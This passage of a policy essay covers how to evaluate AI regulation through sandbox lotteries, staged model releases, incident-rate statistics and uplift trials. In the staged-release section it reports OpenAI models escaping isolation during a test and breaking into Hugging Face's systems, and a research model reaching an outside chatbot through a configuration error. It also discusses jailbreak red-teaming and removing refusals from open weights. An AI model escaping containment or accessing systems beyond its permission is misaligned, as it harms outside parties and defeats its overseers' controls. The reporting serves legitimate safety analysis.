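Suppose 40 eligible firms take part, 20 in the sandbox and 20 on the ordinary route to market. With the power formula used for Stockton, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.9 standard deviations. If half the firms on the ordinary route launched a product within the year, about 94% of the sandbox firms would have to do so for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

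An effect like the one Cornelli and colleagues found would almost certainly go unnoticed. If 6.1% of firms raise money each quarter, about 22% do so at least once in a year. Adding 3.1 points to the quarterly rate increases the yearly share to about 32%. To detect this 10-point gain reliably, the regulator would need about 300 firms in each group. Data on each firm from before the lottery would help, but about 70% of the FCA's applications come from firms no more than two years old, which have little history to measure.

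Countries could combine their results. If all 27 member states ran the same lottery with 40 firms each, the minimum detectable effect would fall to about 0.17 standard deviations. They would need to measure the same outcomes and use the same admission rules, which the Council's planned guidance on evaluation could provide. The combined estimate would average the effects of sandboxes that differ in quality, so Portugal could not use it to judge its own sandbox.

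The trial should also measure outcomes for users. For the loan-screening firms, experts could re-examine a random sample of decisions and count how many applicants the system wrongly refused. Some firms will not launch anything during the year and so will harm no customers, which means that a sandbox that speeds up launches could seem to cause harm. But if the regulator counts only the firms that launched, the two groups may no longer be alike. The regulator should therefore publish both the number of people each group served and the error rate among them.

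Having many users helps less than one might expect, because decisions by the same system resemble one another, as households in the same Kenyan village do. If all 40 firms launch and the experts check 500 decisions from each, they will have checked 20,000 in total. With the same illustrative rho of 0.05, these provide only about as much information as 770 independent decisions. If 5% of applicants on the ordinary route are wrongly refused, the rate in the sandbox group would have to reach about 9.4% before the trial could reliably detect the difference, so the regulator would probably miss a 50% increase in wrongful refusals.

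A second kind of lottery tests a rule and is much more precise. All 40 firms enter the sandbox, and chance decides which of their decisions a person checks before they take effect. With 10,000 checked and 10,000 unchecked decisions, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 percentage points, provided the check works about equally well in every firm. An authority that cannot suspend a legal requirement could still compare two ways of meeting it, such as a quick check and a thorough one. As with the bank exemption discussed under consent, experts would have to genuinely disagree about which is better for the applicants.

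Before admitting any firms, the regulator should publish a preregistered plan that sets the main outcomes, the date of measurement and the method of analysis. Afterwards it should publish results for every firm it admitted, including those that failed or withdrew. It can do this while protecting confidential information, as the Council's principles call for. For example, it can report that three of 20 products wrongly refused too many applicants without revealing how any of them works. Firms will want to keep their failures quiet, but if the regulator publishes only the successes, other countries will overestimate what sandboxes achieve, as readers of the academic nudge trials overestimated what nudges achieve.

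### Learning without a comparison

Many regulators would object that they use sandboxes to learn how a new technology works and where their rules are unclear, while firms learn what the rules require, and that a sandbox is not meant to be an experiment of this kind. In 2026, for example, the FCA brought together firms that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. It wanted to see how its proposed requirements would work in practice, and a trial run of that kind does not need a control group.

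Case studies can also establish some things without a lottery. One product is enough to show that a safety mechanism can pass a laboratory test and still do nothing in ordinary use. The Airlock also revealed problems that nobody could have put into a trial plan without first noticing them, such as harmless features that combine into a medical device.

A trial with a fixed treatment would interfere with some of this work, because a case officer who spots a fault should help the firm correct it immediately. An average effect across seven very different products would also mean little. It would be sensible to run an open-ended sandbox first and a trial later, once the regulator knows which rule it is unsure about.

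This defence only covers claims about learning. A regulator that says its sandbox makes products safer, or that a rule proved unnecessary there, needs a comparison because the claim depends on what would have happened otherwise. Even learning produces evidence that outsiders can check, such as Spain's guidelines. Participants in the Airlock asked for the same thing when they said its value would depend on new guidance.

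### Do sandboxes weaken protection?

Some critics think that sandboxes expose the public to risk for the benefit of firms. The Regulatory Review reports the argument that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without addressing systemic risks. Customers, as well as investors, may trust the label. They could easily assume that a product in the regulator's sandbox is safe, although the regulator admitted it because its safety was still unknown.

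Competition between countries could make this worse. Marcelin warns that developers may choose the least strict sandbox in the EU. Article 58 requires participation in one country's sandbox to carry the same legal effects across the EU, so a lenient authority could affect people in other countries. Almost no AI sandboxes are open yet, so there is little evidence on whether developers will choose this way.

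Other critics say the AI Act protects firms too little, because liability for damage may deter them from joining a sandbox. Both complaints can be right about different cases. A firm that tests a medical device may stay away for fear of a single large claim. A firm that screens loan applications has less to fear, because people who are wrongly refused seldom learn of the mistake, so few can sue over it.

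The Council's procedure for stopping harmful experiments has the same weakness, since an authority can act only on harm that somebody has detected. Checking a random sample of decisions during the test would therefore be worthwhile even in a sandbox with no control group. With these checks, the authority would know when to intervene and could tell the people affected that they have a claim.

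## Staged release of AI models as an experiment

Few people will use an AI product inside a regulatory sandbox. Most people get a new model when its developer releases it, and developers now usually release models in stages, beginning with their own staff. At each stage, the developer can look for problems before giving more people access. A cash trial also starts small, but it has a control group and usually an end date for the payments. A staged model release has a control group or an end date only if someone plans for them.

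### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, and published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for misuse, and outside partners studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

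Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 as it came out, so OpenAI was varying the model rather than the audience. It had to judge the risks of the strongest model from nine months of experience with weaker ones. If only the full version wrote well enough to interest a propagandist, OpenAI could not have learned this from the earlier stages. The delay gave researchers time to work on detection, but by August two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size as the full version, so OpenAI no longer controlled the timing alone.

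### From the laboratory to the public

Developers today mostly widen the audience for one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three phases: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one phase to the next. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Dividing the external phase further gives six stages:

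| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can observe | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, on isolated systems | Dangerous abilities, attempts to escape isolation | The developer |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Behaviour with real tools and confidential data | The developer |
| Outside testing | Specialist organisations and hired attackers | Weak points in the safeguards | The developer, on the testers' advice |
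| Selected customers | A small number of approved firms | Faults in daily use, legitimate work blocked by mistake | The developer and, in 2026, the US government |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Patterns of misuse across many accounts | The developer, unless a government intervenes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Only what other people report | Nobody can go back |

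Weights are a model's parameters in a form that others can copy and run. Many models never reach the last stage, and the earlier stages can overlap. For example, expert attackers were still testing GPT-5.6 while its first customers were using it.

In research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm. Moving to internal use is a big step because the model staff use can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model on replayed records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave.

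People outside the company can suffer harm even before that. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so counting stages from the first customer would leave this incident out.

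Early stages are still useful for finding faults. On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. One incident was enough to expose the fault, just as testing one product was enough to reveal an ineffective safeguard in Britain's AI Airlock.

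Other developers have similar procedures. METR, an independent evaluator, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies set out when to evaluate a model, for example during training and before and after deployment, and when to halt development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its policy forbids it to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the requirement also covers development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy comes close to the published decision table suggested for the invented town, except that the company also judges what "sufficiently" means.

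### The first 20 customers of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave access to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that officials had been seeing previews for a month. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House then cleared a general launch after technical testing. OpenAI set the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

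OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that check answers as the model writes them and can pause or withhold them. The twenty firms can tell OpenAI a lot about legitimate use, because an engineer who cannot get help fixing a security flaw will complain, but much less about misuse, because the government had approved these firms as unlikely to attempt any.

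The government had another aim. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that officials wanted intelligence agencies to find potential threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model. Such a head start may be useful even if nobody learns how the model affects its users.

### Thirty days for the government

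The request came while officials were still writing the procedure it was supposed to follow. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers could give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

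The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

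In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the result amounts to licensing, although the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor's models forced off the market is unlikely to feel free to refuse such a request.

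The Center is a left-leaning think tank, and part of its argument rests on distrust of this president. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also describes an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues nearly the opposite, that the benchmark is a sound foundation and the order should have made review binding. Both complaints can be right, because developers may feel obliged to take part in a review even though no law specifies what they have to show.

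Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on them. This is a weaker reason to hide how results lead to decisions. The government could publish the score above which it will ask for a limited release, and how long the limit will last, without revealing any questions. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the technical testing of GPT-5.6 could have led to a refusal.

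### A rollout with a lottery

A developer that releases a model in stages could learn more by randomizing the order in which groups get access. In this kind of stepped rollout, the groups still waiting serve as controls. Mexico similarly chose by lottery which communities would get PROGRESA first.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a programming model to 4,000 firms. It divides them by lottery into four groups of 1,000 and admits one group a month:

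| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Group B | Waiting | Access | Access | Access |
| Group C | Waiting | Waiting | Access | Access |
| Group D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Access |

Each month, the developer compares the firms that have access with the firms that don't. In the third month it can also see whether the effect grows with practice, because group A has had the model for three months and group C for only one. From the fourth month every firm has access, so the developer cannot measure effects that take more than three months to appear.

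With 2,000 firms in each group in the second month, the formula used for Stockton gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. That is precise enough for outcomes such as task time or the number of faults in finished code. By comparison, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, discussed 16 studies of how AI affects people's performance, with a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, with half the participants given access, has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.53 standard deviations. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the remedies for problems that the experts they interviewed had faced.

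One of these problems is that people in a control group can easily get AI elsewhere. If 40% of the waiting firms use an equally good rival, the measured gap will be only 60% of the model's true effect, and the developer will need almost three times as many firms to detect it. Another is that developers update models and safety filters during a study. A developer running its own rollout can keep the version fixed for a few months, though it should not leave a dangerous fault unrepaired to keep the comparison clean.

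A stepped rollout cannot detect harm that falls equally on every group. Suppose criminals among the early users send fake invoices to firms everywhere, causing 80 additional frauds, 20 in each of the four groups. The waiting firms are hit as often as the others, so the comparison shows no effect. The Kenyan researchers dealt with a similar problem by using distance, since a village shop sells mostly to people nearby, but distance does not limit which firms an online fraudster can reach.

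A lottery would also reveal little about a rule for developers, such as compulsory government access for 30 days. The Center for American Progress names six American companies that develop frontier models. A lottery could apply the rule to three of them, chosen in one of 20 possible ways. Even if the rule did nothing, the chosen companies would be the three safest in one of those 20 draws and the three least safe in another. The most extreme result would therefore have a two-sided p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold, however carefully anyone measured safety.

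The government could assign the rule to models instead. If each company released four models a year, each group would have 12 models and the minimum detectable effect would be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is still very large. A company that did not know which of its models would face review might also prepare all of them for it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

### No incidents among 10,000 users

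Developers and officials usually worry most about rare, serious harm. Suppose 10,000 people use a model and nobody reports a serious incident. If each user has the same probability p of causing one, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the data do not rule out at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

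If 10,000 users try a model without a serious incident, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the incident rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion users would experience 300,000 serious incidents. The true number could also be zero, and a trial with 10,000 users is too small to rule out either.

| Users without an incident | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents among a billion users at that rate |
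|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

A developer could be confident of fewer than 100 incidents among a billion people only after a stage in which 30 million users had no incidents, and a release that large is hardly limited. For the 20 companies that first received GPT-5.6, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 14%, so a problem that affected one company in seven could have gone unseen.

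The calculation also assumes that the developer hears of every incident. If it hears of only one in five, the limit for 10,000 users rises to 15 in 10,000, or 1.5 million incidents among a billion users. A fraud victim may never discover that the criminal used AI, and a company that does discover it may not report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious outcome. Such reports would improve the count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people used each model and for what.

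### How early users differ from later ones

The limit from the rule of three applies only to people like those observed, and early users are rarely typical. Developers choose them for their skill or trustworthiness, and a firm with its own security team will catch mistakes that a household would miss.

Attackers are the most important group missing from a small early release. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack, and one in 100 of those would succeed. A billion users would include 100,000 attackers, 1,000 of whom would succeed. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users would include about one attacker and have a 99% chance of no successful attack. Vetting the trial's users would make a successful attack during the trial even less likely, but it wouldn't change what happens after general release.

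Developers therefore pay people to behave like attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards in many situations. Such testing gives much better evidence on misuse than the experience of 20 approved firms. But the rule of three applies here too. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1%, the rate in the example above.

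Real attackers also learn from one another. One person can post a jailbreak online, and thousands can use it the next day. Incidents then come in clusters, which violates the assumption that they are independent and makes a period without incidents less reassuring than the formula implies.

The ways people use a model also change after release. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an expert who complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they will do after several years of practice. OpenAI acknowledges that capability thresholds cannot capture every way people might combine GPT-5.6 with other tools. A developer can partly prepare for these changes by giving its testers more time, better tools and more practice than ordinary users have, and by continuing to test after release.

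### Turning a model off

If early stages cannot rule out serious harm, it matters a great deal whether the developer can undo the next stage. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly access can end.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company argued that it had to disable both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (a later Fortune report, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing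 the model’s return*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Hosted access is therefore reversible, even for a model already in use around the world. But for 19 days almost everyone lost both models, including people who wanted them for defending computer systems. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, which must have reduced the disruption. A longer withdrawal, or one that left no substitute, would have done much more harm. This is a reason to look hardest for faults in the early stages, before many businesses depend on the model.

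Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It followed a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, without a formal test or agreed threshold. The article also objects that acting after release creates uncertainty for customers everywhere. An earlier decision would have been less disruptive, but hosted access is safer because a model can still be withdrawn after release. The lack of a threshold is the stronger objection, because without one neither Anthropic nor its customers could predict a withdrawal or know how to end it.

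Withdrawing access also doesn't undo what users have already done. It doesn't recover stolen data, and a competitor may have already trained its own model on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

Downloadable weights are different because the developer loses control once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer might offer a model through its own service for six months, find few problems, and then publish the weights. That would be more careful than publishing at once, but the six months would have tested the model together with classifiers, account checks and the threat of losing access. None of these protects a copy on a user's computer, and a skilled user can train away the model's refusals. Before a developer publishes weights, testers should therefore attack a version without these protections,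 with permission to retrain it.

### Five questions for a release

| | Limited preview | General hosted access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thing tested the policy in question? | The same model, for chosen users | Yes, until the developer changes the model or its safeguards | No, if earlier stages relied on hosted safeguards |
| Could the trial detect the effect? | Common faults only, unless a lottery sets the order | Rarer harm, if people report it | Hardly, since the developer cannot see how people use it |
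| Who else is affected? | People whom users or the model may harm | The same people, in far larger numbers | The same, with no central monitoring |
| Would the effect survive scaling? | Defenders may lose their head start | Habits and uses keep changing | Nobody can limit the scale |
| Who bears the risk? | Customers and outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Mostly outsiders, permanently |

Scaling deserves particular attention in cybersecurity, because part of the benefit seen in a preview exists only while most people don't have access. A bank with early access can find and repair flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool, but this benefit may shrink or reverse once attackers get access too. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders.

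### Learning by releasing

Developers argue that they cannot learn everything in a laboratory. OpenAI (2023) said its safety systems had improved through "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step and learning from their use. The company has since urged governments to write rules in the same way, setting safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. It also argues that restricting access does harm by keeping the best tools from people who would use them well, including cyber defenders. It therefore accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 only as a short-term step and opposed making government approval of customers the default.

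The argument for staged release is convincing when it comes to finding faults. No test plan would have listed every legitimate request that GPT-5.6's safeguards might block, and it is better to find these with 20 firms than with millions of users. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to believe that a model is safe, because a release with no control group and few attackers among its users would probably look successful even if the model were unsafe. A developer that earns money from the next stage also has a motive to treat a lack of reported problems as evidence of safety.

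Critics disagree about the remedy. Some want the government to decide whether a model can be released, as it does with drugs. Others worry that the government would decide in secret and, without published criteria or a right of appeal, could favour some companies over others. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but asks Congress to attach conditions such as mandatory disclosure and court review. Its proposal seems the most workable of these, because the power to stop a release is useful in an emergency but easy to abuse if nobody has to explain its use.

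Independent observers could check some of the developers' claims in the meantime. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. For each stage, assessors could publish how many people had access, how many attacks the testers tried and what share of planted incidents the monitoring caught. Readers could use those figures to estimate how much harm was still possible after a preview with no reported incidents.

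## Trial length and the pace of AI

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Finland took five years from announcing its basic income trial to publishing the final results, and the longest payments in Kenya will continue until about 2030. A slow trial does little harm when the policy stays the same, and €560 a month was worth about the same to an unemployed Finn in 2020 as in 2015. But a five-year trial of an AI model would produce results about a product that its developer had since replaced many times.

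### A doubling every 3.6 months

The evaluator METR publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, and that the model usually finishes such a task several times faster.

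Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. After t months, it will have grown by this factor:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The horizon doubles 3.1 times during an 11.3-month trial, growing almost ninefold, and 6.7 times during a two-year trial, growing about a hundredfold. If the best model at the start of the two-year trial can do tasks that take a person an hour, the best model at the end can do tasks that take a person two and a half working weeks.

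Earlier estimates were slower. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for all models since 2019 and 131 days for those since 2023. The choice of rate makes a large difference over two years:

| Doubling time | Growth in 8 weeks | Growth in 11.3 months | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.2 times | 3.4 times | 13 times |
| 131 days | 1.3 times | 6.2 times | 48 times |
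| 3.6 months | 1.4 times | 8.8 times | 102 times |

Over the 12 years of the Kenya trial, the fastest of these rates would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person more than 100 million years, so the formula is useful only over short periods.

### Why the rate may not hold

The rate could rise further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing part of the research.

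The pace of AI progress could also fall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's earlier data with a curve that levels off, and found a plateau plausible. The early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The faster growth that METR measured in November suggests that no plateau had begun by then, but one could still come.

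The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But even small errors compound over time. If 3.6 months is wrong by up to 10% in either direction, growth over two years could be anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

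### Longer tasks and social effects

A model with a time horizon nine times as long is not nine times as useful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

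METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert scores from another index into horizons. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly, though only between June and October. His data are a good reason not to read METR's chart as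 a forecast for ordinary workplaces.

The social effects of AI depend on how people use it as well as on the models. Many Tennessee pupils seldom used their AI tutor, so a much better one would do little for them, and their gains in mathematics are unlikely to grow ninefold in 11 months.

### Three model generations in one trial

The Center for Global Development examined the planned dates of 741 AI-related trials in the American Economic Association's registry. On average, researchers planned for a trial to last 11.3 months. At the usual interval between flagship releases, that covers more than three generations of models. With preparation included, a trial can take two years or longer, and the model it tested may no longer be available when the results come out. The problem affects a growing share of research, because AI-related studies have gone from one in thirty new registrations to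 almost one in five in less than four years.

The Center warns that as control groups take up AI, many trials will compare AI that researchers provide with AI that people have quietly found for themselves. This can completely hide an improvement. Suppose a tutor raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations when a trial begins, and better models increase this to 0.20 by the end. Nobody in the control group uses AI at the start, but half of them use an equally good chatbot by the end. The final gap between the groups is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.10, the same as at the start, so the researchers would conclude that the tutor had not improved.

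Whether this is a fault depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A ministry deciding whether to buy an AI tutor should let the control group use whatever it likes, because pupils will do the same if the ministry buys nothing. A regulator that wants to know how much AI helps a beginner do something dangerous needs a control group without AI. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest keeping AI out with laptops that block it, checks on what participants use, and an amnesty at the end for those who admit to breaking the rules. These methods suit a laboratory study much better than a trial that lasts a school year.

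### Beginners in a laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore experts on written biology tests. That raised the question of whether a beginner with a chatbot could do practical work that might help someone make a biological weapon. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks that summer, the participants worked on laboratory tasks without human guidance. A lottery gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet.

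In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The confidence interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This excludes the 15-point gap that experts and practised forecasters had predicted (27% with AI and 12% without), but not a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to succeed, and with so few successes the trial had little power to detect anything but a very large effect.

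Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend, which seems fair as long as readers remember that the interval includes 1 (no effect).

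The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, whose researcher helped run it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group two of them: GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the control group was still fair, but it measured the effect of a changing set of models, mostly the older ones.

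The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. At the latest doubling rate, METR's software horizon would grow to about 1.4 times its length in eight weeks and more than triple in six months. The laboratory work was the shortest part of the project, so speeding up preparation and publication could save researchers more time than shortening the trial.

### Evidence on newer models

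Results since then are mixed and hard to compare. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet. AI may help much more with such tasks than with physical work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial with no laboratory work. Reflection tested whether its model, Beam, gave a beginner more help with planning than a rival model, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model offered material help. This is weak evidence because the sample was very small and included one extreme result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

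Comparing a new model with a recent rival can also hide gradual change, which one expert in Paskov and colleagues' study calls a "boiling frog" problem. Each model may add little to the one before, while the total change since people had no AI becomes large. Developers can avoid this by keeping a control group without AI, even when they are deciding only about the newest model.

### Faster designs and their limits

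METR's researcher proposes a laboratory trial about every six months. Developers would keep running quick written tests on every model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can actually do. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, which is small next to the cost of developing a frontier model. But the software horizon can triple in six months. He therefore accepts higher risk between trials, which he considers tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards and misuse is unlikely. The proposal would not work for models with downloadable weights. He also wants developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

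Continuous recruitment would shorten the gap, because new participants would join every week and use whichever models were current. Suppose a trial recruits 300 people a year and assigns half to the control group. With the formula used for Stockton, the minimum detectable effect for the whole year is 0.32 standard deviations. If three generations of models appear during the year, each has only 50 users and 50 controls, and the minimum detectable effect for each rises to 0.56. The trial would therefore estimate the average effect across all three generations more precisely than the effect of any one. Researchers would also have to keep recruiting controls, because earlier controls may have had worse search tools than later ones.

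**Testing several models at once** is cheaper than running separate trials because most of the cost is setup and the models can share a control group. Active Site would have needed about 77 more people to measure a second model's effect as precisely as the first. Ranking the models takes far more people. If the gap between two models is a third of the effect of either, detecting it takes about nine times as many people per group as detecting the effect itself. The models in the trial also become outdated at about the same time.

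Researchers could instead repeat the same trial to estimate how the effect grows. Suppose one trial finds that AI raises beginners' success rate by 3 percentage points, and another finds 6 points six months later, each with a margin of 4 points either way. A straight line predicts 9 points for the next trial. But the prediction is twice the second result minus the first, so its margin is √5 times as large, or about 9 points. Even if the trend is linear, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 18. The Center for Global Development points out that a forecast like this also fails when models gain an unexpected new ability. For example, trials of text-only chatbots would have been little help in predicting the effect of talking to one aloud.

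Measuring a trend also requires a stable starting point, and developers change models without announcing it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse far more requests while his team was planning a study. Several experts want developers to guarantee access to fixed versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers use a fixed version, monitor AI use in the control group, and state which people, tasks, setting and AI system a result covers. But if the version is fixed, a long trial will end with a result about an old model.

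Another of these guidelines would make trials slower by setting the threshold for new causal claims at a p-value of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold is sensible for a company's claim that its tutor works, but less suitable for a possible danger, where missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

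Standing teams look like the most useful of these changes, because they would shorten the slowest parts of a trial. METR's researcher thinks that a shortage of skilled people, especially people who can run complicated operations, limits trials more than a shortage of money. A standing team could keep its laboratory, ethics procedures and tasks ready between trials. AI companies could fund it jointly, or government safety institutes could run it. The Center for Global Development says researchers should post interim and final results in a public registry without waiting for a finished paper. Teams could also use AI agents as stand-in participants to find faults in a trial's design, though agents may behave quite differently from people.

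No team can make participants learn faster, however, so an eight-week trial will not show the full effect on someone who needs six months to learn to use AI well. A shared team that depends on AI companies for money and access also needs a contract that protects its right to publish unfavorable results.

### Answers that last

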